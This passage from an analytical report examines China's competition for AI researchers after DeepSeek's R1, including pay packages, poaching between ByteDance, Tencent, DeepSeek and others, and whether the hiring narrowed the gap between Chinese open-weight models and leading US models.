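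Tencent then hired Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that he had joined for up to 100 million yuan, and Tencent disputed the reports, according to The Daily Star's *Tencent hires top OpenAI researcher* (2025). In December Tencent named him chief AI scientist, reporting to the company's president (Caixin, *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI*, 2026). Yao was born in 1998 and studied at Tsinghua and Princeton before joining OpenAI in 2024 (Yu, *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*, 2026). A second OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, joined Tencent's language-model department in July 2026, according to Zheng's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* (2026).

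These hires suggest that Chinese companies did not want only young, domestically trained people after R1. Wu was neither young nor trained in China, and Yao was young but had studied and worked in the United States. Just after R1, Yang told The Star that he was still filling many posts from overseas, typically with people who had first degrees from China and doctorates from the United States. Some overseas hires did not stay. Qiao Siyuan, who had joined Seed from Google soon after Wu, left for Meta that November, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025).

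Headhunters told Xu in 2026 that employers preferred people in their twenties, and that researchers aged 30 to 40 were drifting back to universities and public institutes. The researcher the article gives as an example of this drift had already left industry by early 2024. Allen described the ideal candidate as someone from a famous university who joined a leading AI team on graduating, saw a project through from the beginning, and has worked for three to five years. A beginner hired by Liang would come close to fitting that description after a few years. DeepSeek's rivals were now paying for experience that such people had gained at DeepSeek's expense.

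Guo Daya, first author of the R1 paper, took both his degrees at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, the doctorate jointly with Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, according to Tech Buzz China's *GUO Daya (郭达雅)* (2026). The profile labels him a returnee, although it lists no study or job abroad. In April 2026 the Chinese outlet LatePost, citing unnamed sources, reported that he had moved from DeepSeek to ByteDance. LatePost estimated that his pay could average 100 million yuan a year, depending on the value of his stock options, according to Wang's *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (2026).

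Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin unit, denied the figure of nearly 100 million and said that everyone at Seed had the same pay structure of cash and two kinds of options, which vest over four years, according to Yicai (2026). But he also said some Seed employees could possibly make several hundred million yuan in four years if the business did well enough, according to 氪研社's *豆包，字节的新赔率* (2026). A total of 400 million would average 100 million a year. The denial and the report can therefore both be roughly right, since Li described the terms and the report described what they might be worth if the business did well.

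The best-known figure for staff leaving ByteDance comes from the news outlet Jiemian, which reported in April 2026 that nearly 70 technical staff had left the Seed team in the past year, nearly 30 of them for Tencent. KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff* says that the Tencent group went to work on AI infrastructure and data systems. Later reports appear to count the same people but change the period in which they left. In September, 36Kr assigned the departures to the whole of the previous year, and in November, Ren, crediting Jiemian, again placed them in the past year.

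We can't calculate a rate of loss from the 70 departures without knowing the size of the team. Allen thought ByteDance's losses looked worse than they were because it employs so many AI staff. Another headhunter told Xu that Seed was clearing out people to make room for better ones, so some of those who left may not have chosen to. Still, Tencent clearly wants to hire Seed's staff. A Tencent insider told 36Kr that the company was copying ByteDance's data operation by recruiting for it one position at a time, at double the pay.

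### How employers tried to keep people

ByteDance's main response came in December 2025, eleven months after R1. It told all staff by email that it would spend 35 percent more on annual bonuses, including performance-based options, and 150 percent more on pay rises than the year before. It also raised the minimum and maximum pay at every level (Lv, 2025, *ByteDance Lifts 2025 Bonus Pool by 35%*).

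ByteDance's 150 percent increase is in its budget for raises. If its raises had averaged 4 percent, the larger budget would pay for raises of about 10 percent on the same payroll. Stan (2026), in *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares*, reported this as pay increases of up to 150 percent and bonuses of around 35 percent, and attributed them to Tencent as well as ByteDance. The Hans India's *ByteDance Plans 50% Bonus Hike in 2026, Shifts Rewards Toward Cash* puts the bonus increase at 50 percent in its headline. These reports may describe a single pay rise rather than several.

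ByteDance also introduced ten new job levels. According to 36Kr, people thought these were meant mainly for AI staff, because the old levels could not accommodate top researchers' salaries. The rest of the announcement applied to employees worldwide, so competition for model researchers was only part of the reason for the extra spending.

ByteDance introduced Doubao shares in Seed in October 2025 to tie researchers' pay more closely to their work. The value of ordinary ByteDance options depends on the entire company, including TikTok and its shopping business, so even a major advance in AI may barely change it. Doubao shares follow only the AI business, which makes them closer to an early stake in a start-up. In May 2026, eligible staff could choose to take their year-end bonuses in these shares, according to 凤凰网's *消息称字节Seed豆包股价格升至14.85美元* (2026).

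ByteDance first granted Doubao shares at $10. It held the first buyback in April 2026 at $13.08, then raised the price to $14.85 in June and $17.02 at the end of August, a 70 percent rise from the grant price in less than a year. No outside market sets the price, and 氪研社 notes that ByteDance also controls the buybacks and the rules. If a graduate's package included 2 million yuan of Doubao shares at $10, the same shares would be worth 3.4 million yuan at $17.02. This makes packages reported at different dates hard to compare, and a high figure can partly reflect the employer's own estimate of its prospects.

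ByteDance also protected itself against departures in less friendly ways. An employee told 36Kr that Seed deliberately kept two teams of similar ability in some core research areas, so that if a rival hired one, the other could take over. A smaller company probably couldn't afford this duplication. Around the beginning of September, the press reported that ByteDance had sued a former employee it suspected of stealing technical secrets.

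DeepSeek had fewer defences against poaching. Allen said its core staff were comparatively stable and hardly any had left to start companies. But recent departures reportedly contributed to its decision to raise outside money for the first time, and it imposed an anti-poaching condition on the investors, according to GMT8 Press' *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise*.

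In May 2026 Semafor reported that the Chinese government was restricting overseas travel for AI officials at Alibaba and DeepSeek, much as it does for nuclear scientists. These limits make it harder to leave for a foreign laboratory, but not for a rival in China. They could encourage people to move to a rival whose staff can travel more freely. Semafor also cites Bloomberg's observation that the limits might undercut the companies' efforts to keep engineers.

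### The ordinary graduate market

Most computer science graduates in 2025 faced a very different market. Caixin's *AI Hiring Thaw Helps Relieve Tech Talent Glut in China* (2025) reports that hiring improved that spring as large companies expanded their AI work after R1. One student who had not majored in computer science failed to find a satisfactory job in autumn 2024 but joined a large company's model division the following May. But universities planned to admit 435,000 students to computer science courses in 2024, over 40,000 more than the year before, and employers were asking for better degrees and more internships.

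Of the computer science students who finished their first degrees in 2024, 82.4 percent had found a placement six months later, below the national average. Their starting pay had fallen slightly. At the end of 2024, Baidu's research and development staff was 29 percent smaller than at its 2021 peak. Alibaba's total workforce halved between 2022 and 2025, but largely because it sold a supermarket chain. People changing jobs could typically expect a raise of at most 30 percent, down from the 50 to 100 percent that had once been normal.

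The recruitment site Zhaopin found a similar imbalance within AI. In the first three quarters of 2025, AI vacancies rose 3 percent from a year earlier while the number of job seekers rose 39 percent, according to Lv. The gap narrowed in the third quarter, when vacancies rose 11 percent and job seekers 23 percent. These figures are compatible with a shortage of people who have trained large models, but not with the general shortage of AI workers that employers and recruiters often describe. ByteDance sought more than 5,000 graduates in its 2026 campus drive. If 36Kr is right that each large company gives only a few dozen graduates 5 million yuan or more, around one in a hundred of ByteDance's graduate recruits get such packages.

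## Whether the hiring improved China's leading models

A company that pays a new graduate 5 million yuan a year hopes they will come up with a new method, and Liang built DeepSeek on that idea. Much of the poaching in 2025 and 2026 instead involved paying even more for rivals' senior researchers because of what they already knew about training large models.

### How a training recipe moves

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters and often a long technical report, but they say much less about what they tried and abandoned. 36Kr's 智能涌现 compares this unpublished knowledge to the process settings and manufacturing tricks that early chip engineers could not fully describe in a patent.

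A team working from published papers has to discover many bad choices for itself. Small trials can rule out some, but others only show up at full size. A full experiment can cost more than 100 million yuan in computing power, according to 36Kr. Even a failed experiment that cost only 30 million would equal ten years' pay for a researcher earning 3 million a year. It would also use up weeks of chip time, which export controls make hard to replace. A new hire who saw the same failure elsewhere can save the team that money and chip time.

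When an employee is poached, the old employer usually keeps the knowledge, because other members of the team share it. The new employer therefore catches up without the old one falling back, and the next person to leave takes the knowledge to a third company. 36Kr compares this to cooks changing restaurants, where no restaurant stays ahead for long but more of them serve good food. If this is right, poaching can raise the level of the whole Chinese industry while giving each company that poaches only a short advantage. The effect would also be hard to detect by comparing companies, since those that poach and those that lose people would improve together.

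Companies were already hiring researchers for their knowledge of training methods before DeepSeek released R1. A ByteDance recruiter told 36Kr that the company had only a few hundred names on its list when it began a concentrated search for core researchers in 2024.

### What ByteDance's recruits produced

The best evidence that young researchers produce new methods comes from six projects listed on ByteDance's Top Seed page. ByteDance credits them to recent graduates and interns, and all six have public papers. One of them, VideoWorld, came out of a three-year internship that began long before R1, and the earliest of the others dates from September 2024.

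*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes software for reinforcement learning, also known as verl. In this training, a language model alternates between writing answers and learning from their scores, and the two stages work best with different arrangements of chips. Moving a 70-billion-parameter model between these arrangements can take more than a third of each round. The software reduced this overhead and processed 1.5 to 20 times as much data in a given time as existing systems did. Guangming Sheng, the first author, was at the University of Hong Kong and did the work as a ByteDance intern.

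UltraMem followed in November 2024. Many large models, including DeepSeek's V3, are mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks and use only a few for each token. This reduces calculation, but fetching the chosen networks from memory slows the model when it writes. UltraMem replaces the experts with a very large table from which the model looks up a few entries at a time. In *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network*, Huang, Min and colleagues (2024) measured speeds up to six times those of a mixture of experts with the same number of parameters and calculations. ByteDance also advertises cost savings of up to 83 percent, which is what a sixfold speed-up would save if cost depended only on time.

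UI-TARS, which came out on 21 January 2025, the day after R1, is a model that operates computers and phones by looking at screenshots and then clicking and typing. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported in *UI-TARS* that it scored 24.6 on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, against 22.0 for Anthropic's Claude. They built it by further training Qwen-2-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

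COMET, which came out in February, addresses another weakness of mixtures of experts. The expert networks sit on different chips, and exchanging data between chips takes 47 percent of the running time in several popular models. COMET lets chips start calculating before all the data has arrived. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Comet* that whole models ran 1.71 times as fast on average as with the best existing systems. By then ByteDance was using COMET on clusters of more than 10,000 chips and had saved millions of chip-hours.

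The last of the five, *Multi-SWE-bench*, published in April 2025, is a test for other models that contains 1,632 real software bugs in seven programming languages. The team tested nine models on these and on an existing set of Python bugs, and found that skill in Python carried over poorly to other languages. With one of the three methods tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 52 percent of the Python bugs but only 22 percent of the Java bugs and 2 percent of the TypeScript bugs. ByteDance's own Doubao-1.5-pro was among the weakest of the nine.

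None of these projects can have resulted from hiring after R1. Two papers appeared before it and a third the next day, COMET was already in use by February, and the bug collection took about a year to build. The projects show that students and new graduates were doing valuable work at ByteDance before DeepSeek became famous. Only part of this work can be credited to Top Seed. Xinyue attributes Multi-SWE-bench to a Top Seed recruit who joined in 2024, but describes the people behind UI-TARS and UltraMem only as recent graduates. R1 did influence the Multi-SWE-bench team, which cited it, along with OpenAI's o1 and o3, as a reason to release another 4,723 bugs for reinforcement learning.

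ByteDance chose these projects for an advertisement, so they don't show how many young researchers' projects failed or what experienced colleagues produced in the same period. The credits also simplify who did what, since the UI-TARS paper alone has 35 authors.

In 2026, ByteDance credited junior staff with work on its main products. ByteDance Seed (2026) says that a graduate with less than a year's experience was deeply involved in designing the pre-training of Seedance 2.0, its video model. An intern used reinforcement learning to combine several specialised skills in the language models Seed1.8 and Seed2.0, the latter released in February 2026. Another intern's work on lowering computing costs is now widely used in Doubao.

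These people could have joined after R1, so this is the first research that the 2025 hiring might explain. But companies recruit most of a graduating class the year before it graduates, so someone who started in summer 2025 may have had an offer before R1 came out. ByteDance identifies its recruits only by initials and gives no measurements of their contributions, so outsiders can't check when they got their offers or how much they contributed.

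### Researchers who changed companies

Zhou Chang led multimodal pre-training (training on images and video as well as text) at Alibaba before he joined ByteDance in 2024. 36Kr writes that he quickly made a breakthrough there that became the basis of the Seedance models, but it names no source and does not say what he changed. The colleagues who moved with him may deserve some of the credit, and ByteDance was already working on video. He also moved before DeepSeek released R1.

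Cheng Ye'an's case is better documented. An industry insider told 36Kr that Cheng had been a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 models, moved to Moonshot in 2026 and is listed as an author on Kimi K3's technical report. Author lists can confirm that he worked on both companies' models, but the claim that he mainly improved K3's post-training for coding agents, a strength of Zhipu's, comes only from the insider.

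A researcher who joined Moonshot in early 2026 could still have affected K3, which was released that July, because post-training comes last. But Moonshot could also have learned from Zhipu without hiring anyone, because Zhipu had released GLM-4.5 as an open-weight model in August 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Zhipu also did not fall behind at coding. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) named its GLM 5.3 alongside K3 as able to do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. The two companies' similar strengths could mean that the recipe had spread, or that both had read the same papers.

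Xiaomi, where Luo Fuli leads the MiMo models, may be a third case. By October 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) listed MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash among the leading models that the new Kimi had overtaken. Luo probably helped, but DeepSeek had published the design of V2, so Xiaomi could have used it without hiring her.

ByteDance also wanted someone who knew how to train large models when it replaced the head of Seed, its AI research team. Zhu Wenjia, the previous head, knew search, recommendation and advertising but had not trained large models before taking over, according to 36Kr. Zhu's replacement, Wu Yonghui, had worked on Google's Gemini. Hiring for knowledge of how to train models therefore favours experienced people, the opposite of what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he looked for.

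### How far behind the leading Chinese models are

If the hiring helped much, Chinese models should have moved closer to the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) offers the easiest comparison with early 2025 because it uses one index for the whole period. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the release of its weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December.

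The figure for R1 was measured on its release day, so the comparable figure is 64 days, which means the gap at release had roughly halved. But these are single models, and Meta's Llama 3.1 had been only 71 days behind in 2024, so open-weight models had come nearly as close before R1.

Other general measures show less progress. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 145, up from 139 for R1. OpenAI's o3, released more than seven months earlier, scored 147, although the margins of error overlap. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months, and later estimated an average of four months for the period since January 2026.

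In cybersecurity, the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed somewhat, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. Cybersecurity results may also become a poorer guide to general ability, because Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's skill at writing attacks before releasing its weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

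| Estimate | Earlier gap | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability at release | 130 days (R1, January 2025) | 95 days (K3), 64 days (K3.1 Pro) |
| Epoch AI, general ability, open-weight models | 3 months on average | 4 months on average from January |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | No matching estimate | 6 to 7 months (October) |

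The rows use different tests, so only figures within a row are comparable. Even a single index is hard to use across two years. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of models, so a fixed set is a poor basis for comparing old models with new ones. In their view, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but people can use K3 for it. If so, practical progress has been greater than the number of days suggests.

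All four rows cover only open-weight models, and one covers only selected releases. ByteDance's hiring is the best documented of any employer's, but the company has generally kept its main models closed, so the estimates leave out much of its work and are of little use for judging it.

### Chips, capital and other companies' work

In 2024 Liang said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that money had never been DeepSeek's problem but that export bans on advanced chips were a problem. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also treats computing power as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Zhipu and the start-up MiniMax combined. Epoch AI thinks the gap in ability has stayed fairly constant because the gap in computing power has.

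Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that talent is unlikely to make up for China's lag in computing power. American laboratories have excellent researchers too, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Chinese chips are hard to substitute for Nvidia's, partly because their software is unreliable and poorly documented, according to the article.

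Computing power is also part of the explanation for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot built it on K3 and, by its own account, used substantially more computing power for reinforcement learning. Maier reports that it also reworked its training system so that the extra computing would keep producing gains. Companies pay researchers for the kind of knowledge this work required. Similarly, if COMET speeds up a training job by 1.71 times, the company gets as much from its chips as it would from 71 percent more of them. Good researchers are therefore worth more to a company with many chips, which makes it hard to separate the effect of hiring from that of computing power.

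Funding makes the effect of hiring even harder to isolate. DeepSeek and Moonshot raised large sums from investors, and Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares to the public. This money pays for both chips and researchers, so a company could hire more people and release a better model in the same year even if the hiring contributed little to the improvement.

Companies can learn from what others publish without hiring anyone. ByteDance built UI-TARS on Alibaba's model, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Liang thought that technology held no secrets but that copying it took time and money. A recruit who has already done the work can save a company some of both, but this helps less than gaining something the company could never have built itself.

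A company can also train its model on the output of a better one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. The method can work very well. When DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's smaller models on R1's answers, the smaller model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that such training can cut the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. Developers still need to run their own reinforcement learning for broad reasoning ability, and they need people who know how to do it.

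### DeepSeek after its departures

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 in April 2026, despite losing Luo and, reportedly, Guo Daya. The Hoover Institution found that both papers credited all 31 members of the Key Team. This fits Liang's view that DeepSeek's real protection is a team that keeps learning together, since knowledge shared by 31 people isn't lost when one or two leave.

V4 is a weak test of whether departures hurt DeepSeek. It appeared in the same month as the report about Guo, too soon for his absence to have had much effect. An author list can also include people who left before publication, so 31 names do not prove that 31 people stayed. Models released after V4 will be better evidence. By November 2026, Moonshot had the best open-weight model on Raschka's index, ahead of DeepSeek, but Moonshot also had new capital and had spent heavily on reinforcement learning,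 so DeepSeek's departures may not be the reason.
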